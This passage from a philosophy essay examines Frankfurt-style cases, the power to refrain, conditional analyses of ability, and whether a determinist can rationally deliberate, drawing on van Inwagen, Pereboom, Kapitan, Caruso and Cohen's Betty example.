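Frankfurt partly anticipated this in a footnote, saying that earlier events don't need to have determined the sign. Perhaps nothing determined whether Jones would twitch, but once he did, his decision was bound to follow. An opponent can answer that Jones then had an alternative earlier, before the twitch. In *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, a student journal paper, Loutensock objects that Ginet makes Jones's responsibility depend on whether he could have prevented the sign, which assumes that responsibility needs alternatives. That seems right, but Ginet can make the same objection to anyone who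 assumes that responsibility doesn't need alternatives.

John Martin Fischer has defended Frankfurt's case even on the assumption that the twitch determines the decision. He thinks the example only has to show that a lack of alternatives isn't what would make Jones blameless. It doesn't have to prove by itself that determinism and responsibility are compatible. If determinism threatens Jones's responsibility for some other reason, that needs a separate argument.

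The discussion so far concerns responsibility, and the dilemma is weaker when the question is whether Jones decided. Someone can believe that determinism would excuse everybody and still believe that people in a deterministic world make decisions. That person could accept that the twitch determined Jones's decision and still count it as a decision. Only someone who thinks that earlier events can never determine a real decision could accuse Frankfurt of begging the question about whether Jones decided.

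### Cases that don't rely on a sign

Later writers have tried to answer the dilemma without assuming determinism. In a 1998 case by Alfred Mele and David Robb, Black starts a process in Bob's brain that will make Bob decide at a set time to steal a car, unless he decides on his own at that time to steal it. The process runs whatever Bob seems likely to do, so Black doesn't need a sign of what Bob will decide. Bob doesn't know about the process, and his own undetermined deliberation leads him to decide at exactly the set time to steal the car.

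If Bob's deliberation had been about to produce the opposite decision just then, Black's process would have had to override it. But if Black has already blocked every route to the opposite decision, it's no longer obvious that Bob's deliberation was undetermined.

Derk Pereboom and David Hunt have used a different design, in which the agent would have to do something else before he could decide otherwise. In Pereboom's best-known version, Joe is tempted to claim a tax deduction that he isn't entitled to. He could decide against it only if he first paid more attention to the moral reasons than he has so far. He can pay that much attention whenever he likes, but doing so wouldn't guarantee that he'd be honest. If he does, a device in his brain will make him decide to cheat. He never does, and he decides to cheat without the device doing anything.

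Critics such as Ginet can reply that Joe did have an alternative. He could have been thinking about the moral reasons when he actually decided to cheat, and then he wouldn't have decided on his own at that moment. This may matter to whether he was to blame. But thinking harder about honesty isn't the same as deciding to be honest, and either way Joe would have ended up intending to cheat.

This case comes closest to showing that someone can decide when no other decision was possible and nothing had determined the one he made. But it leaves a gap, because if Joe had thought harder, the device would have produced his intention, and someone might deny that *he* would then have decided anything. Frankfurt noticed a similar gap in his own case, granting that it was "in a way" up to Jones whether he acted on his own or because Black intervened.

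### The power to refrain

Maria Alvarez argues that cases like Frankfurt's fail because of this gap. If Black manipulated Jones's brain, the result would be something that happened to Jones, not something he did. So Black can't make it inevitable that Jones decides on A, only that Jones either decides on A or ends up, without deciding, in a state that Black caused.

She and Helen Steward think that to act is to use a power that one could have refrained from using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the reasoning behind such views. We distinguish what people do from what merely happens to them. A person doesn't *do* anything when a noise wakes her, or when she blushes or has an obsessive thought. One explanation is that she couldn't have avoided these things. If that's right, an event is something she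 did only if she had the power not to do it.

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Steward explains this in terms of settling things. When Mara decides at ten, she is supposed to be the one who settles where she will work. But if the past and the laws had already fixed the answer long before she was born, nothing was left for her to settle. The hour from nine to ten would be something that happened in her, as a blush does. To settle the question, Mara only needs to have been able to hold off from deciding just then, even if she couldn't have chosen the job she thought worse.

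One reply is that "settle" has two meanings here. Mara settles a question when she stops being uncertain about what to do. She might also settle a fact, in the sense of making an indefinite future definite. Determinism rules out settling facts, but not settling questions. Steward could answer that settling a question is only a change in Mara, and that we still need to know what makes it something *she* did.

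Her opponents can explain that without appealing to alternatives. Mara decided by comparing the jobs and responding to what she found, and she would have responded differently to a better offer from the school. But good reasons can't usually stop someone from blushing, and people don't blush in order to achieve something. Chrysippus made a cruder version of the same point with his roller.

There are also apparent counterexamples, such as an addict who takes a drug because of an irresistible urge. Taking it still seems to be something he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Alvarez has replied to such examples. A natural reply is that even the addict could have waited a few more seconds or used his other hand. But that is a very slight power to refrain, and it isn't clear why having it should make the difference between acting and not acting.

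Philosophers who think of agents as causes also disagree about whether alternatives are necessary. According to the same entry, Richard Taylor and Ned Markosian hold that a person can cause her action without having been able to do otherwise. So Steward's conclusion needs more support than the claim that Mara, and not just some event in her brain, causes her decision.

The biggest problem with the view is its implication that if determinism is true, nobody has ever done anything. If physicists discovered that determinism is true, it would follow that no one had ever made a cup of tea. Steward accepts the implication and concludes that determinism must be false, because we obviously do act. But we might reasonably be more confident that people make tea than that making it requires an undetermined power to refrain.

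### Whether "could" means "would if she chose"

A compatibilist can try to avoid this difficulty by agreeing that Mara needed the power to decide otherwise, but holding that "she could have" means "she would have if she had chosen to". Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this idea through G. E. Moore, Dickinson Miller and A. J. Ayer. It was popular until J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it. The main problem is that someone may be unable to make the choice. Lehrer's example is a man who can't touch red sugar balls because he can't choose to, even though he would if he chose to.

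The problem is worse for decisions than for bodily actions. "Mara could have decided on the school" would have to mean that she would have decided on the school if she had chosen to decide on it. If choosing to decide on the school is the same as deciding on it, this conditional is trivial. If choosing to decide is an earlier choice, we can ask whether she could have made that choice, which starts Locke's regress.

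A compatibilist can use a condition other than a choice, and say that Mara would have decided on the school if it had offered her more money. That may well be true, and if so, her decision was sensitive to reasons. But she may still have been unable to decide on the school for the salary it actually offered. Similarly, Lehrer's man would have taken a sweet if he hadn't had his aversion, but because he had it, he couldn't choose to take one.

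Ordinary judgements about what people could have done also depend on which facts we hold fixed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mugger demands Keyne's money or his life, and Keyne hands over his wallet. He could have refused, in that he controlled his arm and knew how to keep the wallet. But if we hold fixed that he was rational and valued his life far more than his cash, it seems he couldn't have. Some philosophers use this flexibility to define alternatives at the level of the agent rather than physics. But if Keyne hesitated and then made up his mind to hand over the wallet, we can know that he decided to without knowing whether he could have refused.

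Sekatskaya and Schurz add that incompatibilists can't win just by refuting particular versions of the conditional account, because a better version might turn up. They need a positive argument, and the best known is the consequence argument, which Ginet published in 1966 and van Inwagen in 1975. If determinism is true, everything people do follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. Nobody has any control over the distant past or the laws, so nobody has any control over what follows from them, including their own decisions.

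Even if that argument succeeds, it shows only that determinism takes away a kind of control. Showing that nobody can decide without that control requires a further argument, such as Steward's. Frankfurt's case is also a problem for compatibilists who think that decisions need alternatives in the conditional sense. Because of Black, it's false that Jones would have done B if he had been inclined to choose it, so they have to explain how Jones could still decide.

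### When intuitions divide

Locke's thought experiment is especially useful because people with different theories can agree about it. Someone who thinks free will requires an undetermined choice can agree with a determinist that the man stays in the locked room voluntarily. That agreement is good evidence that a person can decide on an action she couldn't have avoided.

Frankfurt's case hasn't produced the same agreement. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, a paper by a compatibilist, argues that his story shouldn't persuade anyone who starts from the ordinary view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. On this account, people who find the story convincing have been misled by a bad argument. If most people's verdicts on Jones follow from what they already believed about alternatives, we can't learn who is right by counting them.

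The versions of the case with and without Black differ only in what would have happened if Jones had been about to decide on B. Anyone who says that Jones decides in one version but not in the other has to explain how Black made the difference when he did nothing. She has to explain this even if she doesn't share Frankfurt's intuition about the case.

Steward can avoid it by saying that Jones decides in both versions. With Black in the next room, he can still refrain from deciding, because anything Black then produced in him would not be his decision. Determinism is different because it would work through Jones's own thinking, and she believes it would leave him no power to refrain. Stories about bystanders can't test that belief. A story in which earlier events determine everything Jones thinks would test it directly, but she would say he doesn't decide and a compatibilist would say he does.

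Steward has to explain why, if the laws of nature turn out to be deterministic, someone who weighs two jobs for an hour and settles on one hasn't made a decision. Her opponents have to explain what distinguishes deciding from blushing, if not the power to refrain. Sensitivity to reasons is a fairly good answer.

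## What a deliberator must believe about her alternatives

Neither Locke's man in the locked room nor Frankfurt's Jones has any reason to doubt that he has an alternative. If Locke's man had known about the lock, it's hard to see how he could have weighed his dinner appointment against the company. So a deliberator may need to believe that her alternatives are open, even if they don't have to be.

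That would be a problem for determinists. If determinism is true, only one of the two jobs is metaphysically open to Mara at nine. So if she believes in determinism, and deliberating commits her to believing that both jobs are open in that sense, she contradicts herself whenever she deliberates. Deliberation-incompatibilists think that determinists are in this position. Deliberation-compatibilists think that someone can deliberate rationally while believing that causes beyond her control determine everything she does.

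"Rationally" has a fairly narrow meaning in this dispute. As Caruso uses the word, a rational deliberator has no inconsistent beliefs that bear on what she is deliberating about. He couldn't rationally deliberate about whether to walk home or fly there under his own power, because he believes that humans can't fly.

### The charge of inconsistency

Richard Taylor thought that nobody can deliberate about an act unless she takes it to be up to her. According to Kapitan, Taylor meant that she must think her choice alone will determine what she does, and that she can't think this if she expects earlier conditions beyond her control to produce the choice. Ginet argued that a deliberator must believe her choice will be effective. He thought determinism makes every choice ineffective, so a determinist either can't choose at all or knows that she is constantly deluded.

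In van Inwagen's version, anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows by deliberating that she believes she can do A and believes she can do B. He concludes that rejecting free will condemns a person to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency", because she contradicts her theory with everything she deliberately says or does.

Applied to Mara, the argument goes like this:

1. Mara is deliberating about the two jobs, so she believes that she can take the hospital job and that she can take the school job.
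2. She also believes in determinism.
3. If determinism is true, there is one job that she can't take.
4. So if she sees what determinism implies, she believes that there is one job she can't take.
5. This contradicts her belief that she can take either.

Many determinists will reject the third step, because they think a person in a deterministic world can still do things she doesn't do. Chevarie-Cossette points out that their beliefs are consistent even if they are wrong about ability, since people can rationally believe something false. Galen, the ancient physician, could deliberate rationally about whether to bleed a patient, even though he wrongly thought it might help.

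In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen sets a higher standard. He stipulates that a rational deliberator has no false belief about whether determinism is compatible with the ability to do otherwise, and he assumes that the two are incompatible. By that standard, Mara could be deliberating irrationally just because she is mistaken about this philosophical question, which seems too harsh.

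The argument is a greater threat to determinists who agree that determinism would leave Mara unable to take one of the jobs. Pereboom accepts this, so he needs to deny that deliberating commits her to believing she can take either job, at least in the sense of "can" that determinism rules out.

Kapitan thinks Ginet's version has a separate weakness, because it depends on what "ineffective" means. If it means that a choice makes no difference to what the person does, determinism doesn't make choices ineffective, because Mara's choice can be an essential link in the chain of causes that ends with her email. If it means only that earlier events determined the choice, determinists do think all choices are ineffective, but Ginet would still have to show that a deliberator must believe her choice isn't determined.

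### Believing that one option is closed without knowing which

Kapitan shows that a determinist can believe that whatever she does is already determined without believing, of any particular option, that she is determined to take it. Similarly, someone can believe that one ticket in a raffle will win without believing of any particular ticket that it will win. So Mara's belief that her choice is determined doesn't imply that, when she thinks about taking the hospital job, she believes that taking it is determined. An argument that she contradicts herself by deliberating is mistaken if it relies on that inference.

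Another version begins with the plausible idea that people don't deliberate about what they already believe they will do. If Mara doesn't believe that she will take the hospital job, she presumably doesn't believe that anything has determined her to take it. But she can lack that belief without believing that her choice is undetermined, and only a belief that it is undetermined would contradict determinism.

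To show an inconsistency, the incompatibilist has to say that Mara believes, of each job, that nothing has yet determined whether she will take it. Since she expects to take one of them, she would then believe that at least one of her future acts is undetermined, which determinism denies. So the dispute is about whether her sense that both jobs are open must include the belief that nothing has yet determined which one she will take.

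Kapitan thinks it doesn't. He imagines a companion asking the hiker at the fork whether he knows of anything that will cause him to take one path or the other. The hiker says no, and that as far as he can tell it's entirely up to him. His answer is about what he is aware of, and he may well be justified in giving it. But nothing in his experience could justify the much stronger claim that no past or present condition has determined which path he will take.

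Pereboom suggests something similar in a passage that Caruso quotes. People who deliberate do assume that they "can" take each option, but this "can" often means only that they don't know that they won't. Often it isn't definite enough to be a claim about either knowledge or metaphysics. That seems true of Mara, who at nine o'clock is thinking about night shifts and hasn't considered whether the laws of nature leave both jobs possible.

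### The room with two doors

Van Inwagen's best-known example is meant to show that not knowing which option is closed isn't enough for rational deliberation. If it were enough, determinists would have nothing to worry about. In the example, a man is in a room with two doors. He believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen asks us to imagine him deliberating about which door to leave by.

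It seems that he can't, at least not rationally. Yet both ways out are epistemically open to him. He isn't certain whether he will leave by the left door, and leaving by it is consistent with everything he believes. The same goes for the right door.

The case threatens deliberation-compatibilism because a determinist might seem to be always in the man's position. She believes that every option but one is closed to her, and she doesn't know which one is open. If the man can't deliberate about which door to leave by, a deliberation-compatibilist has to explain why the determinist can deliberate about anything.

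Dana Nelkin, whom Caruso quotes, says that the man can still deliberate about which door to try, and even about which handle to jiggle, but not about which door to open. Chevarie-Cossette describes a similar case, in which Beau is deciding between two films and learns that one is no longer showing, but not which one. Beau can consider which cinema to try first, which film he would choose if both were on, or how to find out what is showing. But he is irrational if he keeps deliberating about which film to see as if he had learned nothing.

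Taylor had used a soldier to make the same point. The soldier knows that the daily order about carrying arms has been posted, that his superiors enforce it, and that he has no choice but to obey. He doesn't know what today's order is. Taylor's defenders say that he can't deliberate about whether to arm himself. The example is less convincing than the two doors, because a soldier can usually disobey and take the punishment, while the man in the room can't walk through a locked door.

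Kapitan mentions a way to dispute even the two-door case. If deliberating about whether to try the left door is already deliberating about whether to leave by it, then the man does deliberate about leaving by it, just without much confidence that he will succeed. People do deliberate about things that may well fail, such as applying for a job that has fifty applicants. But an applicant can improve her chances of getting the job she prefers by applying for it, whereas the man's preference for the left door won't unlock it. According to Chevarie-Cossette, almost everyone in the debate agrees that deliberating is irrational in cases with this structure, including the philosophers who think that determinists can deliberate. Those philosophers therefore need more than ignorance to explain how determinists can deliberate.

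### Pereboom's two conditions

Pereboom's answer, in his book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), is that a rational deliberator has to meet two conditions. Both concern her state of mind, and neither requires her to believe that determinism is false. *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* gives them in full. The first is **epistemic openness**. For each option she is considering:

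- she isn't certain that she will take it, and she isn't certain that she won't; and
- either (a) her taking it is consistent with every proposition that is settled for her at the time, or (b) if it's inconsistent with one of them, she doesn't believe that it is.

As before, treating a belief as settled means disregarding any doubt about it. Clause (b) is there because people don't notice everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose Mara treats it as settled that she will look after her sister's dog every Thursday evening, and that new staff at the hospital work on Thursday evenings. Together, these beliefs conflict with her taking a job at the hospital, but she hasn't noticed. She can still deliberate rationally about the job. If she noticed the conflict, she would have to stop treating one of the beliefs as settled or stop considering the job.

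Pereboom's condition allows a deliberator to believe that she will take a particular option, as long as she isn't certain of it. Cohen states a stricter version that rules out even the belief. If Mara believes at half past nine that she'll end up at the hospital, but takes her doubts about it seriously, she meets Pereboom's condition and fails Cohen's. Decision theorists also ask how confident a deliberator can be about her own choice.

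The second condition is **deliberative efficacy**. To deliberate rationally between two options, she must believe of each that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, she would, under normal conditions, take it on the basis of that deliberation.

Both ideas appear earlier in Kapitan's work. In 1986 he proposed that someone regards an act as open only if she presumes that she would do it if and only if she chose to, and that neither doing it nor not doing it follows from what she believes. The following case shows why he needed both conditions. Nadia, in an ice cream shop, believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But she dislikes the taste and knows it would give her a rash, and she has come to believe that this will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't deliberate about having it.

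Randolph Clarke later considered requiring a deliberator to believe, of at least two acts, that she can perform whichever one she chooses on the basis of deliberating about it. According to Cohen, Clarke put this forward without endorsing it. Nelkin's condition is that a deliberator has to believe her deliberation will explain why she does one thing rather than the other, as thinking about a lunch menu can explain why somebody orders an appetiser rather than a salad.

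Nelkin's phrase "rather than" helps to show what is wrong in the two-door room. If the unlocked door happens to be the left one, the man gets out by picking it and would still be in the room if he had picked the right door. So his thinking can make the difference between leaving and staying, but not between leaving by the left door and leaving by the right. Hilary Bok gave this diagnosis in 1998. Mara's thinking, however, can make the difference between working at the hospital and working at the school, even if earlier events determined how her thinking would go.

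The table applies both of Pereboom's conditions to the man in the room, to a determinist choosing between two jobs, and to someone who is already certain that she will take the hospital job.

| Agent | Epistemic openness | Deliberative efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Man in the two-door room | Passes. Leaving by either door is consistent with what he treats as settled. | Fails. He believes that one door would stay shut even if he judged it the best way out. |
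| Ordinary determinist | Passes. She doesn't know which job she is determined to take. | Passes. She believes that she would take whichever job she judged best. |
| Someone certain she will take the hospital job | Fails. She is certain of what she will do. | Passes. She believes that she would take the school job if she came to judge it best. |

Pereboom's claim that the determinist meets the efficacy condition doesn't depend on the conditional definition of ability, to which Lehrer's man with the red sugar balls is a strong objection. The condition uses the same kind of "if" as that definition, but Pereboom isn't defining ability. He can agree that the determinist is unable to take one of the jobs. He claims only that she can rationally believe both conditionals, one for each job, and that she doesn't also need to believe that she is able to take each job.

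The efficacy condition needs some repairs. It doesn't usefully apply to someone who judges neither option best, as when two jobs seem equally good, so Chevarie-Cossette suggests replacing "judged best" with "chosen". This would also help with weakness of will. Cohen describes a millionaire deliberating about how much of her income to give to charity, who suspects that she may give less than she ought to. Her deliberation seems perfectly rational, although she doubts that she will do what she judges best. Cohen uses the example against a strict reading of Daniel Dennett's view that the outcome of deliberation must be a decisive factor in what happens, but it is also a difficult case for Pereboom unless his words "under normal conditions" cover it.

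The deliberation also has to be effective in the right way. In another of Chevarie-Cossette's examples, an eccentric dean promises to offer somebody a job if he deliberates about whether to accept it. Deliberating would get him the job, but he would be deliberating about accepting an offer he knows he doesn't have yet. Pereboom's version deals with this by requiring that the person would act *on the basis of* the deliberation.

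### Whether the difference is the right one

Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, calls Pereboom's defence the most sophisticated available but argues that it fails. He thinks Pereboom cannot explain the relevant difference between a situation in which deliberating would be irrational and one in which deliberation-compatibilists think it is fine.

The efficacy condition does at least distinguish the man in the two-door room from the determinist, though the difference takes some care to state. The condition concerns what would happen "under normal conditions", and locked doors aren't quite normal. If we imagined the lock away, the man would leave by whichever door he judged best, and he would meet the condition. To exclude him, we have to count the actual lock among the normal conditions, as Cohen assumes. An incompatibilist can then ask why we hold the lock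 fixed when we test the man, but don't hold the past and the laws of nature fixed when we test the determinist. If we did hold them fixed, she could never have reached the other judgement.

A fairly good answer is that the lock and the determining causes operate at different points. The lock would stop the man after he had made up his mind, whereas the causes of Mara's judgement come before it and affect her action through it. Nothing would then stop her from acting on whatever she concludes. The condition concerns what would follow if her judgement were different, so we have to let the causes of the judgement vary while holding fixed everything that would come between the judgement and the act.

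That explains how the cases differ, but Widerker could still ask why the difference matters to whether deliberating is rational. Nadia's case helps answer this. After ruling out chocolate, she has 32 flavours left. Kapitan supposes that an astrologer has convinced her that she is already determined not to choose one of them, but hasn't told her which. He thinks it would be unreasonable to conclude that she must go without ice cream. She is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a flavour only by choosing it.

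Kapitan says this still holds if Nadia is a full determinist who thinks it is already determined which flavour she will choose. If instead 31 of the 32 tubs were empty and all the lids were on, comparing pistachio with lemon would be pointless. She should ask which tub has ice cream in it, just as the man in the room should find out which door is unlocked. But if all the tubs are full and only determinism rules out the other 31 flavours, nobody in the shop can tell her which one she is determined to choose. She will find out by choosing, and comparing pistachio with lemon is part of how she chooses. So deliberation has a purpose for the determinist that it doesn't have for someone facing empty tubs or locked doors.

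This answers the objection as it applies to the doors, but Widerker also compares deliberating to composing a poem. Suppose experimenters rearrange a man's brain while he sleeps, so that soon after waking he will be forced through a process in which he seems to himself to be composing a poem. They tell him so, and he believes them. He would presumably regard his impression of composing as an illusion. Widerker thinks deliberating also involves an impression of controlling one's thinking, and that a person has reason to distrust this impression if she believes something else fixed every step.

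The efficacy condition doesn't obviously help with this case, because the man may well believe that he would write down whatever line he judged best. A compatibilist could reply that the experimenters had a particular poem in mind and bypassed his taste, while the ordinary causes of Mara's thinking include her own taste and memory. But the experimenters could have worked through his taste. Cohen's counterexample, about a deliberator who believes that someone will manipulate her, is constructed in roughly this way.

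### Caruso's morning

Rather than start with conditions, Caruso offers a proof from his own experience:

1. If someone can deliberate rationally while believing that causes beyond his control determine his actions, then deliberation-compatibilism is correct.
2. Caruso did both this morning.
3. So deliberation-compatibilism is correct.

While deciding what to wear, he considered the weather, his plans and whom he might see, and he believed in determinism throughout. He says he is more certain of these facts than of any philosophical argument against them. He models this on G. E. Moore's claimed proof of an external world, which relied on everyday facts that Moore thought nobody could seriously doubt.

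Caruso admits that opponents can run the argument backwards. They agree that if he did both, deliberation-compatibilism is correct, but they think they have good arguments against it, so they conclude that he didn't do both. Both arguments rely on the same conditional, so logic alone doesn't favour either one. The choice between them depends on whether his memory of the morning is better evidence than his opponents' arguments against deliberation-compatibilism.

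Caruso's opponents could claim that he doesn't believe in determinism and only thinks he does. Caruso says this assumes what they need to prove. He also thinks that if someone thinks he believes something, then he does believe it. That is doubtful, because people can be wrong about their own beliefs, as when someone sincerely says that she trusts her brother but never lends him anything. Still, an opponent doesn't need to claim this. Van Inwagen can grant that Caruso believes in determinism, because his charge is that a deliberating determinist holds two conflicting beliefs.

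Caruso thinks his opponents' more promising reply is that he deliberated, but not rationally. His proof is weakest against this reply. He can remember comparing shirts, but he can't tell from memory whether his beliefs were consistent, since people often fail to notice when their beliefs conflict. His example shows that a determinist can deliberate, but whether a determinist can do so without contradiction depends on what deliberating commits him to believing. To answer that, Caruso has to rely on Pereboom's two conditions. He says he met both, because he wasn't certain which shirt he would pick and nothing he treated as settled ruled out the one he chose.

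Kapitan thinks that when determinists deliberate and deny believing in undetermined choice, their denial is some evidence that they lack the belief. He grants that it's notoriously hard to show that someone lacks a belief. But he thinks the incompatibilist has to show that the hidden belief is there, because people shouldn't accuse others of inconsistency lightly. He suggests that only experimental psychology may be able to settle the matter.

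### Consistent but uncomfortable

Even if a determinist's beliefs are consistent, she might find it hard to keep them all in mind while she deliberates. Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, argues that compatibilists must also demonstrate convincingly that believing in determinism doesn't put a deliberator under great psychological strain. He thinks the cases they had offered up to then didn't do this, and he offers his own, which is meant to show someone deliberating as a determinist with neither inconsistency nor strain.

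This changes which evidence is relevant, because checking a belief for consistency doesn't show whether it is stressful. A person on a glass floor high above a street can consistently believe that it will hold her and still find it hard to take a step. Caruso's morning is better evidence on this point than it was on consistency, since he seems to have got dressed without difficulty. But choosing a shirt is an easy test. A determinist deciding whether to leave her husband may find it much harder to think that the past has already fixed what she will do, and Caruso's experience of getting dressed doesn't show whether she would.

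It's also debatable how much strain would matter. If the strain only makes deliberating unpleasant, deliberation-compatibilism, which is a claim about rationality, is still true. Strain would matter more if determinists could deliberate only by putting determinism out of their minds. They would then have no contradictory beliefs, but van Inwagen could say that they had to stop thinking about their theory to live.

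### Having no opinion about one's alternatives

The compatibilists discussed so far mostly accept that a deliberator believes she can take each of her options, and argue about what "can" means. Van Inwagen had claimed that all philosophers who have thought about deliberation agree that nobody can deliberate about an act unless she believes it's possible for her to perform it. Levy's *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* rejects this requirement, which many philosophers have followed van Inwagen in accepting. The requirement was supposed to be neutral about what kind of possibility the deliberator believes in. So if it's false, deliberation requires neither Taylor's belief in undetermined choice nor a weaker belief in epistemic openness.

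There is a good case that someone can deliberate without believing that her options are open, if she has no opinion either way. James, for instance, merely assumes that both of his streets to work are clear. At most he needs to think that he *might* be able to take each street, which Cohen describes as the alternative to van Inwagen's view. It's much harder to defend a deliberator who believes that her options are impossible. Chevarie-Cossette gives the example that nobody could deliberate rationally about whether to spend the weekend on the Moon or on Mars.

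Chevarie-Cossette notices that James is a problem for Pereboom too. If James has no belief about whether the streets are clear, he also has no belief that he would get to work by Oxford Street if he decided to go that way. So he fails Pereboom's efficacy condition, although nothing is wrong with his deliberation. Chevarie-Cossette therefore replaces both required beliefs with beliefs that a rational deliberator must *not* have. Van Inwagen's requirement becomes that she must not believe there is an option she can't take, even if she doesn't know which one. Pereboom's becomes that she must not believe there is an option she would fail to take if she decided on it.

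Both conditions require only that a deliberator not believe her alternatives are closed. James now meets both, because he has no opinion either way. The man in the two-door room fails both, because he believes that he can't leave by one of the doors and that he wouldn't get through it if he decided to. So we can't tell from his case whether his deliberation is irrational because of his belief about his abilities or his belief about the effects of his decision. A determinist who thinks the past has left her unable to take one of the jobs holds the belief about ability without the belief about effects.

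## Objections from manipulation and from disbelief in alternatives

According to Pereboom, a determinist can deliberate rationally as long as she isn't certain what she will do and believes that she would act on whatever her deliberation favoured. Cohen and Chevarie-Cossette both argue that this isn't enough. Cohen describes a woman who expects neuroscientists to manipulate her. She seems to meet both conditions, but he thinks this expectation prevents her from deliberating rationally. Chevarie-Cossette argues that someone who believes she has no alternatives can't rationally decide anything, and so can't rationally deliberate either.

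### Betty's two buttons

Betty has two buttons in front of her. If she presses the left one, she gets $1,000. If she presses the right one, Oxfam gets the money. If she presses both at once or neither, nobody gets anything. She is in debt and badly wants the money, but she believes Oxfam would use it to help people who are far worse off. She knows she often acts selfishly, though not always.

She also believes that a team of neuroscientists can alter her brain by something like radio, and that they have already tossed a coin to settle which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will make her either a little more selfish, so that she decides on the left button, or a little less, so that she decides on the right. They won't change her judgement about which button she has most reason to press. She doesn't know how the coin landed. Unlike Frankfurt's Black, who steps in only if he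 has to, these neuroscientists will intervene even if Betty would have pressed the button the coin selected anyway.

Cohen thinks that Betty can't rationally deliberate about which button to press. He notes that Dana Nelkin, who believes that determinists can deliberate, has the same intuition about a similar case. He then changes what Betty believes about the causes of her choice:

1. Neuroscientists will influence her while she deliberates.
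2. Neuroscientists tossed the coin long ago and programmed her at the beginning of her life to press the button it favoured.
3. Her community trained her to reason in a certain way before she was able to do anything about it, and in her circumstances this training ensures that she will press a particular button.
4. She had an ordinary upbringing, and the past and the laws of nature determine how she will reason and which button she will press.

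In every case, Betty has no idea which button she will press. Cohen sees no difference between neighbouring cases that could affect whether she can deliberate, so if she can't deliberate when she expects the neuroscientists to interfere, she can't when she merely believes in determinism. He concludes that a rational deliberator must not believe that she isn't the source of her actions, in a sense of "source" that determinism rules out.

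Cohen models this on Pereboom's argument about responsibility. In Pereboom's first case, neuroscientists make Professor Plum kill someone, and later cases gradually replace them with ordinary determinism. Pereboom concludes that determinism would leave nobody morally responsible. Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, calls the manipulation argument the most powerful contemporary objection to compatibilism about free will. Cohen thinks the arguments about Plum and Betty either both succeed or both fail. That would be awkward for Pereboom and Caruso, who accept the argument about Plum but think that determinists can deliberate.

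### Watching billiards on television

Cohen also supports his verdict on Betty with a principle that he calls Causal Influence. Suppose that someone believes all of the following:

- Another agent will do one of two things, and not both.
- She can't causally contribute to the agent's doing either of them.
- Given the laws of nature, one of them would be enough to make a certain event happen.
- Given the laws of nature, the other would be enough to stop it from happening.

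According to the principle, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to permit the event.

In Cohen's example, Alex is at home watching a live billiards match. If the player strikes the cue ball to the left, the striped 14 will go in, and if he strikes it to the right, the solid 7 will. Alex knows he can't affect the shot, so he can't rationally deliberate about whether to permit the 14 to go in. Betty can't affect what the neuroscientists do either, and what they do is enough to make her press one button or the other. Cohen infers that she can't deliberate about which button to press.

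Caruso replies that, however the coin landed, one of the buttons will go down because Betty decides to press it. The chain of causes runs through what he calls her "agential structures", whereas no chain that leads to a billiard ball going in runs through Alex. Caruso proposes that this is all the causal influence deliberation requires, and that a deliberator only has to avoid believing that she lacks it. Alex believes that he lacks it, but Betty doesn't believe that she does, so Caruso thinks Betty can deliberate in all four cases.

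Cohen anticipates a reply like this, in which his opponents add an exception to the principle for events that concern the person's own decision. He admits that the exception would give the right result for Alex and allow Betty to deliberate. But he finds it ad hoc, and since he doesn't expect his opponents to agree, he calls the outcome a stalemate.

The exception seems well motivated, though. Deliberation is supposed to end in a decision of one's own, so it naturally matters whether an event will come about through that decision. Cohen's wording also makes Betty look more like Alex than she is. Alex would have to deliberate about whether to *permit* a shot, as if he could veto it. Betty is wondering which button to press, not whether to permit herself to press the left one.

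Caruso expects Cohen to answer that Betty would also need some influence over the coin toss. He thinks this confuses the control someone needs to deserve blame with the much weaker control she needs to deliberate. This distinction lets him accept Pereboom's argument about Plum and reject Cohen's about Betty. Cohen points out that if the two kinds of control are separate, then, surprisingly, someone might rationally deliberate about which action to perform while knowing that it isn't up to her which one she performs. Caruso could reply that "up to her" is ambiguous, because what Betty does depends on her decision even if her decision depends on things outside her control.

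### What Betty's judgement can change

Caruso's defence of Betty is less convincing in the case where the neuroscientists interfere while she deliberates. Suppose she concludes that Oxfam should have the money. If the neuroscientists are making her more selfish, she will still decide on the left button, just as she would have if she had concluded that she should keep the money. Her decision makes a button go down, but her judgement has no effect on which one. Since Betty knows this, weighing her debts against the needs of strangers seems as pointless for her as comparing the exits is for the man in van Inwagen's two-door room.

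It's therefore doubtful that Betty meets Pereboom's efficacy condition. Cohen says she does, because the condition concerns what she would do "under normal conditions". Betty thinks she may act against her judgement, so she doesn't regard her conditions as normal. Cohen compares her to Brian, who is supervising a children's party when a friend texts to ask for help moving furniture that evening. Brian thinks it would be best to help, but he suspects the party will leave him feeling too selfish to do it. He can still deliberate rationally about whether to help.

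But Brian presumably thinks that judging it best to help makes him more likely to help, whereas Betty thinks her judgement makes no difference. And if Betty can ignore the neuroscientists because of the word "normal", it's hard to see why the man in the room couldn't ignore the lock for the same reason.

Cohen also considers a weaker condition, suggested by Pereboom, that a deliberator only has to believe she *might* act on her judgement. Betty believes this, since the coin may have landed in favour of the button she judges best. But the man in the room can also believe that he might get out by the door he judges best, so the condition can't explain why he is unable to deliberate.

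Caruso grants that Betty meets the conditions and that her beliefs are consistent, although he mentions that a critic might dispute their consistency. Disputing that, or denying that she meets the efficacy condition, looks more promising than insisting that she can deliberate.

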